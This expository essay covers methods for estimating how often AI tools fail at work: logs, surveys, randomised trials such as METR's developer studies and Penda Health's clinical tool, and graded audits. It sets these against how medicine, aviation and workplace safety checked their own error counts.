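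Records of whether colleagues later accepted a piece of work are limited evidence of whether it was wrong. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejected requests in its sample, which included changes by both AI agents and people. A rejection shows that the code was wrong only if the reason was a bug, and maintainers may also reject a change because somebody else has already fixed the problem or because the project no longer needs it.

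### Who holds the logs

Most logs belong to AI developers and the employers that use their systems. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that telemetry studies are possible where someone can carefully control how a tool is deployed, as its maker can. It cites Meta, which reported that its programmers accepted 22% of its coding assistant's suggestions. Outsiders can't use that figure to work out how many suggestions were wrong.

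Baumann and colleagues and Tang and colleagues avoided this dependence by using logs that developers had made public. However, their samples consist of volunteers, and about 69% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from one product, Claude Code. Sessions can also be missing from the logs. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned a further 10% of sessions without logging them, and each of those sessions scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73 to 66.

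Companies that hold logs have reasons to publish selectively. A developer can advertise a 65% improvement without revealing the rate it started from. An employer that finds 500 wrong invoices in its logs may worry about lawsuits or losing customers. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues describes weak incentives to share such information, which companies often treat as proprietary. It draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, so it shows which obstacles practitioners and researchers face but not how common each one is.

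Several of these obstacles would remain even if every company wanted to publish. A single request may pass through several systems with separate logs, which engineers find hard to piece together. Analysts often have no correct answer to compare an output with, or they get one late and at high cost. Human reviewers are expensive and may not keep up as use grows. Suppliers also add features so quickly that a company may be comparing this month's assistant with a substantially different one from last month.

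Privacy limits what employers can do with their own records. In the hypothetical office that sent the $20,000 quote with the missing zero, the manager could trace the loss to the AI draft only by linking the assistant's log to emails, invoices and customer complaints. The linked record would also show who approved the quote, how briefly they looked at it and what else they had asked the assistant that day. Removing names only partly protects staff, because times and details can still identify a person. Weekly totals protect staff better, but the manager could no longer follow one quote from draft to loss.

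Sharing logs with outside researchers is even harder. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

### Asking the people behind the logs

A survey can cover AI use that the employer's logs don't. Participants in the NIST workshops said that staff with approved AI tools may still ask an AI service some questions through a personal account or device.

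People can also explain what they were trying to do when they wrote a prompt or changed a draft. Rao and colleagues note that even Clio, a system Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its Claude models, can't definitively establish what a user intended.

An employer can combine logs and surveys by asking staff about particular logged events. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which staff discard 300 and send 700. The employer picks 100 of the discarded drafts at random and asks the people who rejected them why, on the same day. They say 40 were wrong and the other 60 were in a style they disliked or were no longer needed, which implies about 120 wrong drafts among the 300. A month later, the employer asks about a random 100 of the sent drafts, and staff report that five turned out to be wrong, which implies about 35 among the 700. The estimated failure rate is therefore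 15.5%, about half the 30% the employer would get by counting every discarded draft as a failure and every sent draft as a success. The estimate may still be too low, since staff can't report mistakes that nobody has found.

The follow-up a month later could also ask what each mistake cost and whether a customer noticed, which the assistant's log wouldn't show. The employer should choose the drafts itself and remind people who don't answer. According to the NIST workshops, people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so relying on volunteers would exaggerate the failure rate.

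The same questionnaire could ask how much staff use AI outside the approved assistant. If they say that one AI draft in five comes from a personal account, the office produced about 1,250 drafts, 250 of which are missing from the log. The estimate would be rough, because people's reports of their own technology use often differ widely from logged use.

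## Controlled field studies and graded audits

The hypothetical office could learn from logs and follow-up questions that 6% of its AI drafts contain a mistake, but not how many mistakes the staff would have made without AI. To find out, a researcher could toss a coin for each of the next 1,000 documents, so that the assistant drafts about half of them and employees write the rest. Because the assignment is random, both halves should contain a similar mix of easy and difficult documents. Reviewers who don't know which documents came from the assistant would then grade all of them against the same checklist.

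Suppose they find mistakes in 30 of 500 AI drafts (6%) and in 40 of 500 employee-written documents (8%). The checklist gives a failure rate that includes mistakes no user had noticed, and the comparison group shows what difference AI made. AI may have reduced mistakes here, even if most employees could truthfully report having seen an AI error. But with so few documents, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The researcher would need about 2,500 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

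### Remembered and measured time savings

The best-known test of workers' beliefs about AI measured time rather than mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

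The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools in the first half of 2025. After each task they reported how long they had worked on it, including any changes a reviewer requested. Most also recorded their screens, and the researchers went through 143 hours of footage.

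The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they put the reduction at 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times were also self-reports, since the developers logged their own hours. They could apparently say how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken without AI. In a survey of AI failures, "Did this document contain a wrong date?" is a question about an event. To answer "Did AI cause this mistake?", respondents have to imagine the same work without AI, which is the kind of judgement the developers got wrong.

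The trial doesn't show how often AI wrote faulty code. Correcting AI's mistakes would have added to the measured time, but so would writing prompts or waiting for answers. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They also warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and only 44% had used Cursor before.

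### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

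METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI would save 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, it would save 23% of the total. But if the developer holds back the first four, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

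Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes that developers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026 than its first trial had found, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, gives a speedup of 6% for the whole sample and between 5% and 25% depending on the context. One of its higher estimates, 20%, rests on assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

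Workers' own estimates of the speedup from AI are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut a 100-minute task to about 33 minutes. At the speedups measured in the second trial, the same task would take new recruits 96 minutes and returning developers 82.

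Exaggeration may explain only part of this gap. The respondents had newer tools than many of the trial's participants, and could count tasks that developers had kept out of the trial. They may also have included work they would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without it but isn't very important. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

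The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suspects that knowing about the first trial made them more accurate, but it may have made them too pessimistic instead.

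AI companies also use such surveys to judge how much their models speed up research. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Underestimates and uninformative answers

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a review by Lobentanzer (2026), describes an earlier trial in which freelance developers were asked to build the same simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 56% faster. They estimated their gain at about 35%.

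Lobentanzer attributes the different results to the tasks, because AI helps more with a short, self-contained exercise than with a large project the developer already knows well. The developers' estimates varied much less than the measured effects. They estimated a 20% gain in METR's first trial, where the measured effect was a 19% slowdown, and a 35% gain in the Copilot trial, where it was a 56% speedup. Two trials can't establish a pattern, but people may tend to report a moderate benefit whatever the actual effect, in which case no single correction would fix their answers.

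Survey answers can also be right on average about the direction of an effect when each person's answer is almost no guide to their own case. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. Heavier use of the scribes was associated with slightly less documentation time, but physicians who thought they were saving time were no more likely than the others to have saved any.

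### Clinical errors at Penda Health

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without an AI tool that double-checks clinicians' work, the child "would have just gone home". Njeri may be right, but METR's developers were wrong when they made the same kind of claim. Njeri's employer, the clinic network Penda Health, has taken part in two studies that compared clinicians with and without the tool.

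The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what clinicians typed during a visit. It showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it, and the study compared the two groups across 39,849 patient visits between January and April 2025.

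To count errors, 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know that the study concerned AI or which clinicians had used it. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5 against written examples, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Korom and colleagues summarise the results as relative reductions and as the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together, these imply the underlying error rates. For diagnosis, one error avoided in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the rate without AI must have been about 35%. The same calculation gives the other rates:

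| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | About 28% | About 19% | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | About 36% | About 32% | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | About 55% | About 48% | 13% | 13.9 |

These rates measure clinicians' errors, not the AI's. A survey limited to AI mistakes would have left out the many errors that clinicians made without the tool, and so would have missed the tool's main benefit.

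Some of the improvement may be in record-keeping, because the physicians graded written records, not consultations, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. Penda also coached clinicians in the AI group from March and showed them how their handling of red alerts compared with that of their peers. In the first month, before this coaching, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer serious problems unresolved than those who couldn't. The results therefore apply to the tool and the coaching together.

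OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and helped analyse the data. The graders did not know which group each visit belonged to, which limited OpenAI's influence on the scores. The physicians' grades showed a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while grades from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a 22% reduction. A company that relies on AI to grade AI-assisted work could therefore overstate the benefit.

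All the clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect "substantial". The graded records also show an improvement, with 13% fewer treatment errors, but whether that is substantial depends on what the errors would have done to patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda had outcome data for only about 39% of visits.

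### From fewer errors to healthier patients

A newer trial at Penda focused on patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine). Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

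Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and at one clinic 585 of the 675 patients saw clinicians without AI. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, AI could have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one more.

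This result is compatible with the error reductions in the earlier study. Reviewers of 2,000 visits in the new trial also rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with AI more highly. But graders in the earlier study found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, while treatment failed for only about one patient in 50 in the new trial. Most of the errors evidently caused no detectable harm within two weeks, so preventing many of them may change few outcomes.

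Agweyu and colleagues also had an expert panel review 1,000 pieces of the AI's advice that came with red alerts. The panel judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, a combined 4.2%. This is a true failure rate, but only for red alerts, so it excludes cases in which the AI showed a green tick and missed a serious problem.

The harm bad advice does also depends on whether anyone follows it. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Since the panel had rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, clinicians must often have disregarded good advice. The same caution could have protected patients from some of the 42 bad alerts.

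### Grading answers about the news

An audit can measure a failure rate without a comparison group. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reported on 3,062 answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing and context, among other criteria. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers.

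A fixed standard is especially useful here because few readers check whether a cited article supports the answer. But "significant issue" covers more than false statements. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. A factually correct answer could still count towards the 45% if its source was missing or misleading.

The broadcasters chose the questions and put many of them to every assistant in several languages. They did not draw a random sample of what people ask AI, so an employer can't use the 45% to estimate how often an assistant will make a mistake in a letter or spreadsheet. News is also a hard subject, since an answer that was right last week may now be out of date. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have found better answers with an ordinary web search.

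As with the coding tools, the overall rate depends on the mix of products. Gemini's answers had significant issues 76% of the time. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35%. If a group of users got only one answer in ten from Gemini, their combined rate would be about 39%. These figures describe versions from mid-2025, and the companies behind the assistants have since released much more capable models.

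The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because AI assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. Publishing the criteria and example answers lets outsiders judge whether the grading was too strict.

### Does method or money explain the results?

There are enough studies of AI in programming to compare them by method. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of productivity. It divided each gain by the spread of individual results so that different measures, such as time and lines of code, could be compared. The average gain was 0.33 on this scale, so a typical developer with AI would outperform about 63% of developers without it.

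The average effect varied widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory effect was clearly different from zero, but with just three company studies and four open-source ones, a real gain in either setting could have gone undetected. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between randomised and other studies. Studies they judged less prone to bias had smaller effects (0.08 compared with 0.50), but that difference could be due to chance.

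Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the same field in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Results based on developers' opinions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistically tested results included substantially more neutral and negative findings. That agrees with METR's first trial, but the opinions and measurements in the review often come from different studies, so it can't show how far individual developers misjudged their own work.

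Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation in *Vibe Coding*, a broader review. They suspect that AI produces real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse in older, more complicated projects. This would fit both the Copilot trial and METR's first trial, but none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test it.

It is unclear whether vendor funding explains the differences. Maier and colleagues tested six characteristics of the studies, including setting, programming language and the participants' experience, but not funding. Michels and colleagues put vendors' publications in their lowest tier of evidence, but they were judging credibility and didn't measure bias. Funding is also hard to separate from setting. Staff of GitHub and its owner Microsoft helped run the Copilot trial, and the large gain it found could be due to their involvement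 or to the short, standard exercise it used.

In medicine, some vendors' figures can be compared more directly with outside tests. According to Lobentanzer, Microsoft advertised that its AI scribe DAX saved five minutes per patient visit. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, those with DAX spent 1.7% less time on notes than those without a scribe, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Microsoft's figure may have covered more than note-writing, and physicians in the trial used their assigned scribes in only about a third of visits.

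Epic, a maker of hospital software, reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays in one health system measured 0.63 and found that, at a threshold hospitals might use, the model missed two thirds of septic patients. Epic's scores were clearly too optimistic for that system, whether because of commercial interest or because the patients differed.

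The two Penda studies reported results on different outcomes, so funding may not explain why their findings differ. OpenAI funded the first, which reported fewer errors, while academic researchers led the second, which found no significant change in treatment failure. Both studies also assessed the quality of diagnoses and treatment plans, and both found an improvement.

### What small trials miss

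Controlled studies usually cover few workplaces, and often unusual ones. Penda audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback before it introduced AI Consult, so the tool had fewer mistakes to prevent than it might have had at a less organised clinic. The developers in METR's trials were volunteers, and by the second trial the keenest users of AI were the least willing to take part. Employers will find it harder to form a comparison group as more of their staff refuse to work without AI.

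Participants also know that researchers are watching. A clinician whose manager tracks every ignored alert may read alerts more carefully than usual, and a developer recording their screen may take fewer breaks. Researchers can hide which group each worker was in from the people who grade the work, as Korom and colleagues did, but they can't hide from workers whether they are using AI.

Results also go out of date quickly. The second Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and Nature Medicine published it about a year later. Even during the first Penda study, OpenAI was close to releasing better models than GPT-4o, which the clinics used. An improved model may make fewer mistakes, but it won't necessarily cause less harm, because people may check it less or give it harder work.

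Small samples can easily miss rare failures. Before the first Penda study, the company audited 100 outputs from an earlier version of AI Consult and found none unsafe, though one could not be graded. That result is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 3%. The later review of red alerts found 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate, though it covered a newer version and only the most serious alerts.

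Even thousands of patients are too few to measure how often AI causes severe harm. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that AI had caused among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Even if reviewers missed no such events, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean more than 200 seriously harmed patients a year. Simulations based on the trial's early results suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

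## How medicine, aviation and workplace safety checked their counts

Hospitals, airlines and factories were counting failures long before they used AI, and they also had to deal with unreported errors and faulty memories. In each field, researchers have counted the same kind of event by several methods, which gives an idea of how much each method misses.

### Medication errors

Medication errors are fairly easy to define, because each dose a nurse gives has a written order to compare it with. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review, describes direct observation as the standard way to find them. An observer follows a nurse, notes every dose and then compares the notes with the prescriptions.

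Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared observation, chart review and incident reports for the same 2,556 medication doses at US hospitals and nursing facilities. A pharmacist confirmed 457 errors. Observers had caught 300 of them and chart reviewers 17, while only one appeared in an incident report. The error rate was about 18%, but a count based on incident reports alone would have put it at 0.04%.

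Nurses can report an error only if they realise they made one. A nurse who misreads an order will probably also record the dose as correct, so a chart reviewer won't find the mistake either.

Asking nurses directly can uncover more errors. In *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department*, nurses completed 987 report forms in a month and reported 288 errors, many more than the hospital's usual incident system detected. The researchers also knew how many doses the nurses had given, so they could calculate an error rate. It was 1.2%, far below the 18% in the American study. The hospitals and definitions differed, and the Swiss figure also leaves out every error the nurses didn't notice.

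Even good methods can miss many cases. A review published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a 1998 comparison by Jha and colleagues of ways to detect injuries caused by medicines. Of the 617 injuries found by at least one method, chart review found 65%, automated surveillance 45% and voluntary reports 4%. Only 12% turned up in both chart review and automated surveillance. Each method alone missed at least a third of the known injuries.

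### Harm in hospital records

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm from medical care. They studied 795 records of patients admitted to three American hospitals in October 2004. In the first method, trained reviewers searched the records for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigated whether each one pointed to harm. A physician then checked their conclusions. The other two methods were an automated search of discharge codes, called Patient Safety Indicators, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems.

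| Method | Harmful events found | Share of all 393 | Events resulting in death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review with triggers | 354 | 90% | 4 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 9% | 4 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% | 0 |

The voluntary systems contained none of the eight events that ended in death, although staff might be expected to report the worst events even if they ignore minor ones. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety is unlikely to explain the missing reports.

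The methods' event counts add up to exactly 393, although methods applied to the same patients would normally find some of the same events. Classen and colleagues may have credited each event to only one method, which would understate how many the other methods found. If the methods didn't overlap, the record review missed half the deaths.

A more thorough check at one hospital supports the main result. A physician-led team examined all the hospital's records on the sampled patients, including their longer medical histories. The trigger review had identified 94.9% of the patients this team judged to have been harmed, and the voluntary system had identified none. But both reviews relied on written records, so neither could find unrecorded harm.

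The institute that developed the trigger tool partly funded the study, and all the study's authors had ties to the institute. They counted harm whether or not it was preventable, so not all 393 events were medical errors. More than half involved only temporary harm that needed treatment.

### Asking pilots how often things went wrong

In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the rate of fatal aviation accidents by 80 percent within ten years. NASA wanted to track less serious events that might precede accidents, such as bird strikes and engine trouble, so its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service interviewed pilots by telephone from April 2001 to December 2004. The service completed almost 30,000 interviews, about 25,000 of them with airline pilots, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009),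 a review that NASA requested.

NASA spent several years preparing its survey of pilots. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes a trial with about 600 pilots. Postal questionnaires cost $67 each, and the 70% of pilots who returned them left 4.8% of the questions blank. Telephone interviews cost $85 each, but 81% of pilots took part, and they answered every question.

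To help decide how far back NASA's survey should ask pilots to remember, a researcher asked five pilots to list four weeks of take-offs and landings from memory, then again from their logbooks. Based on the results, the researcher recommended asking about a single week. But few pilots have a serious problem in any given week, so NASA would have needed many more interviews with a one-week period. It eventually chose 60 days as a compromise between cost and reliability.

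The survey also asked pilots how many hours and flight legs (single flights from take-off to landing) they had flown in the period, then how many times each kind of event had happened. This let NASA calculate rates per flight hour or per leg. Most AI surveys don't allow comparable calculations.

Finding a representative sample was harder. NASA used a public register of pilots, which pilots could opt out of and which didn't show who worked for an airline. To find airline pilots, NASA selected people with certain qualifications, including a flight engineer's certificate. Older jets needed a flight engineer but newer ones don't, so requiring the certificate favoured senior pilots, who tend to fly larger aircraft. The National Research Council found that wide-body aircraft made up 29% of the aircraft in the survey but 17% in official traffic data, while small aircraft made up about 7% in the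 survey and 19% in the traffic data.

The two reviews put the response rate for airline pilots between 64% and 69%, depending on how they treated people NASA couldn't trace. That is far higher than the roughly 2% of people emailed who responded to METR's recent survey of technical workers. When NASA's researchers later invited 1,000 pilots to answer online instead, only 128 did.

### More bird strikes and engine failures than the official records

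The survey implied a much higher rate of bird strikes than the records of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did. NASA asked about every strike, while the FAA required reports only of those that caused significant damage. GAO cites an estimate that up to 80% of strikes never reach the FAA's database. So the survey could have found real events that the records missed, even if its exact rate was wrong.

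Engine failures caused more controversy. According to Nolan Law Group (2020), NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said at a press briefing that if a method reported four times as many engine failures as other sources, that would cast doubt on the method. He thought the true rate was already well understood.

*Analysis of NAOMS Questionnaires*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, offers a more specific explanation. A pilot who loses thrust may think the engine has failed, when a later inspection would show that a component attached to it was at fault. The survey therefore probably counted more kinds of event than the FAA did, so its higher rate didn't prove that the FAA was missing engine failures or that the pilots were wrong about what they had seen.

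Several pilots could also report the same event, because an airliner has at least two in the cockpit. Analysts could have corrected for this by dividing each report by the number of crew, but NASA hadn't asked which aircraft an event happened on, partly to protect pilots' anonymity. About a quarter of the airline pilots had flown more than one model during the period, so analysts couldn't tell how large the crew was for the events they reported.

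Some results did follow real changes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when keeping the cockpit door closed became far more important, pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passengers about 300 times per 100,000 flight hours, down from about 800. This suggests that the survey could detect a large change, but not that either rate was accurate.

### The dispute over the data

NASA had not fully analysed the results when interviewing ended. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009) suggests that the results would probably have been forgotten if the Associated Press hadn't requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, arguing that publication could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. A US House committee held hearings in October 2007, and NASA began releasing edited data that December.

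NASA denied hiding the results. According to SpaceNews, it said it had ended the project after a 2004 review raised concerns about the survey's reliability. NASA also worried that outsiders could identify individual pilots. GAO shared the worry about identification but noted that the Census Bureau and other agencies let approved researchers use sensitive records under strict conditions.

The edited data were much less useful. NASA grouped the interviews by year, which hid seasonal changes, and put hours flown into broad categories, which made the rates less precise. The expert groups NASA had brought together to assess the survey never got the raw data either, and they disbanded without agreeing on whether the results were valid.

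The National Research Council recommended against using the public data to estimate rates or trends. Its reasons included an unrepresentative sample, vague questions, and questions that pilots couldn't answer without an inspection after the flight. Many pilots had also rounded their answers, and a substantial share of the nonzero event counts were implausibly large. The council also found implausible figures for hours and flight legs, which made the denominators for the rates unreliable.

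A few such answers can ruin an estimate, as has happened in surveys of cybercrime losses. NASA had built few automatic checks into its interviewing software, partly because it didn't want to second-guess pilots. The lack of checks may have encouraged pilots to finish the interview, but it also let typing errors through.

GAO was more favourable and called the project "a successful proof of concept". GAO mainly assessed how NASA planned and carried out the survey, while the National Research Council also examined the answers. Both reviews support the idea of surveying pilots, but neither shows that this survey's rates were accurate.

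The survey was also too small to measure the rarest events. NASA wanted to detect year-to-year changes of 20%, and calculated that 8,000 interviews a year would be enough for about half its main safety questions. A statistician who had worked on the project estimated that measuring complete engine failures would require surveying about 40,000 pilots.

### Reports that explain but don't count

NASA also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts read each report and enter the details in an anonymous database. These accounts can show why a crew misunderstood an instruction, for example, which a count of misunderstandings can't.

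Researchers can't calculate failure rates from the reports, because nobody knows what share of events people report, and that share can change suddenly. In 2006, reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky. Pilots might have become more willing to report the mistake without making it more often.

NASA designed the telephone survey to complement this system. If the survey showed an event becoming more common, experts could look for its causes in the written accounts and other records. The voluntary system receives no reports of uneventful flights, but the survey contacted pilots whether or not they had anything to report, so it also recorded the hours flown by pilots who had seen nothing go wrong.

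### Injuries at work

American employers with more than ten staff, except in some low-hazard industries, must log work injuries that need more than first aid. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects injury counts and hours worked from a sample of employers and uses them to calculate national injury rates.

Rosenman and colleagues (2006) checked these figures in Michigan for 1999 to 2001 by matching the Bureau's cases with other records, including workers' compensation claims and reports of occupational disease. They estimated that the national system missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses. The estimate rose to as much as 68% when they used capture-recapture to allow for cases missing from all the records. Compensation rules and employers' logs don't cover exactly the same cases, which may explain part of the gap.

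Amputations are harder to dispute. Largo and Rosenman (2015) used medical records and other sources to count 4,140 work-related amputations among Michigan residents between 2006 and 2012. The official estimate, based on employers' logs, was 1,770.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, publishes employers' injury reports alongside results from a household survey. Employers must report certain serious injuries and any that keep a worker from normal duties for more than seven days. In the Labour Force Survey, a random sample of households answer questions about accidents at work in the past year. For 2023/24, the survey estimate was 604,000 injured workers, while employers reported 61,663 non-fatal injuries to employees.

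Most of this tenfold gap comes from minor injuries that employers don't have to report. But the household survey records how long people were off work, so the regulator can compare injuries of similar severity. It estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they should. It relies on official reports for deaths, because the victims can't answer a survey.

### What transfers to AI

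If staff rarely report problems with an AI assistant, an employer shouldn't conclude that it rarely fails. Voluntary reports captured one of the 457 medication errors, four of the 393 harmful hospital events and about 4% of the drug injuries. These shares differ too much to be used to correct other counts of reports. If a company's staff reported five AI errors, the true total would be 125 at the highest of these rates and almost 2,300 at the lowest.

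An employer could adapt the hospital trigger method to search for AI mistakes. In the hypothetical office, reviewers could look for corrected invoices, reissued quotes and customer complaints, then check whether an AI draft caused each one. That would take much less time than grading all 1,000 drafts. It would still miss mistakes that nobody corrected or complained about, so the reviewers should also grade a random sample of drafts that had no triggers.

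Surveys can find problems that never reach official records, as Britain's household survey does with injuries. To produce a failure rate, an AI survey would also have to ask how much people use AI. The National Research Council thought NASA should have asked pilots to consult their logbooks where possible. Office workers don't keep a logbook of AI use, but their software could show them how many documents it had drafted that month.

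The engine-failure dispute shows why surveys and records need the same definitions. If a survey covers any wrong answer from an AI system but the company's log includes only those that harmed a customer, the survey will have a higher count even if both are accurate. NASA could have avoided some of its other problems by agreeing with the FAA beforehand on the survey's purpose and planning how to publish the data without identifying anyone. Both steps would matter at least as much for AI, because companies may not want to release figures that make their products look bad.

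### What doesn't transfer

Doses and flight hours are much clearer units than AI tasks. Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions to prepare a report and gets one wrong, which spoils the report. The failure rate is 0.5% per action but 100% per report. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. In NASA's preliminary figures, flight legs averaged 1.5 hours on small airliners and 4.9 hours on wide-body ones. If both hit one bird per 1,000 legs, the small airliners would have more than three times as many strikes per hour. But hours and legs have fixed meanings, whereas a software update can change how many actions an agent takes.

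Medicine and aviation also usually have a clearer standard for what should have happened. An observer can compare a dose with the doctor's order, and a mechanic can inspect an engine. A summary or business advice has no single correct version, so competent reviewers may disagree about it. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress often disagreed.

AI systems also change much faster than medicines or aircraft. NASA began planning its survey in 1997 and finished interviewing in 2004. An AI survey on that schedule would describe products that most companies had stopped using years earlier.

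Because AI changes quickly, trends in its failures are also harder to measure. The National Research Council noted that a survey's biases matter less for trends if they stay about the same from year to year. If pilots always report half of all bird strikes, the survey will still show whether strikes have doubled. With AI, a new model may make fewer mistakes but write so convincingly that users notice a smaller share of them. Reported failures would then fall faster than actual ones.

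A pollster could ask which AI product and version each respondent used, keep the reference period short and repeat the survey every few months. But splitting the answers by product and version leaves fewer people in each group. If 8,000 respondents were spread evenly across ten AI systems, each system's failure rate would be based on only 800 people.
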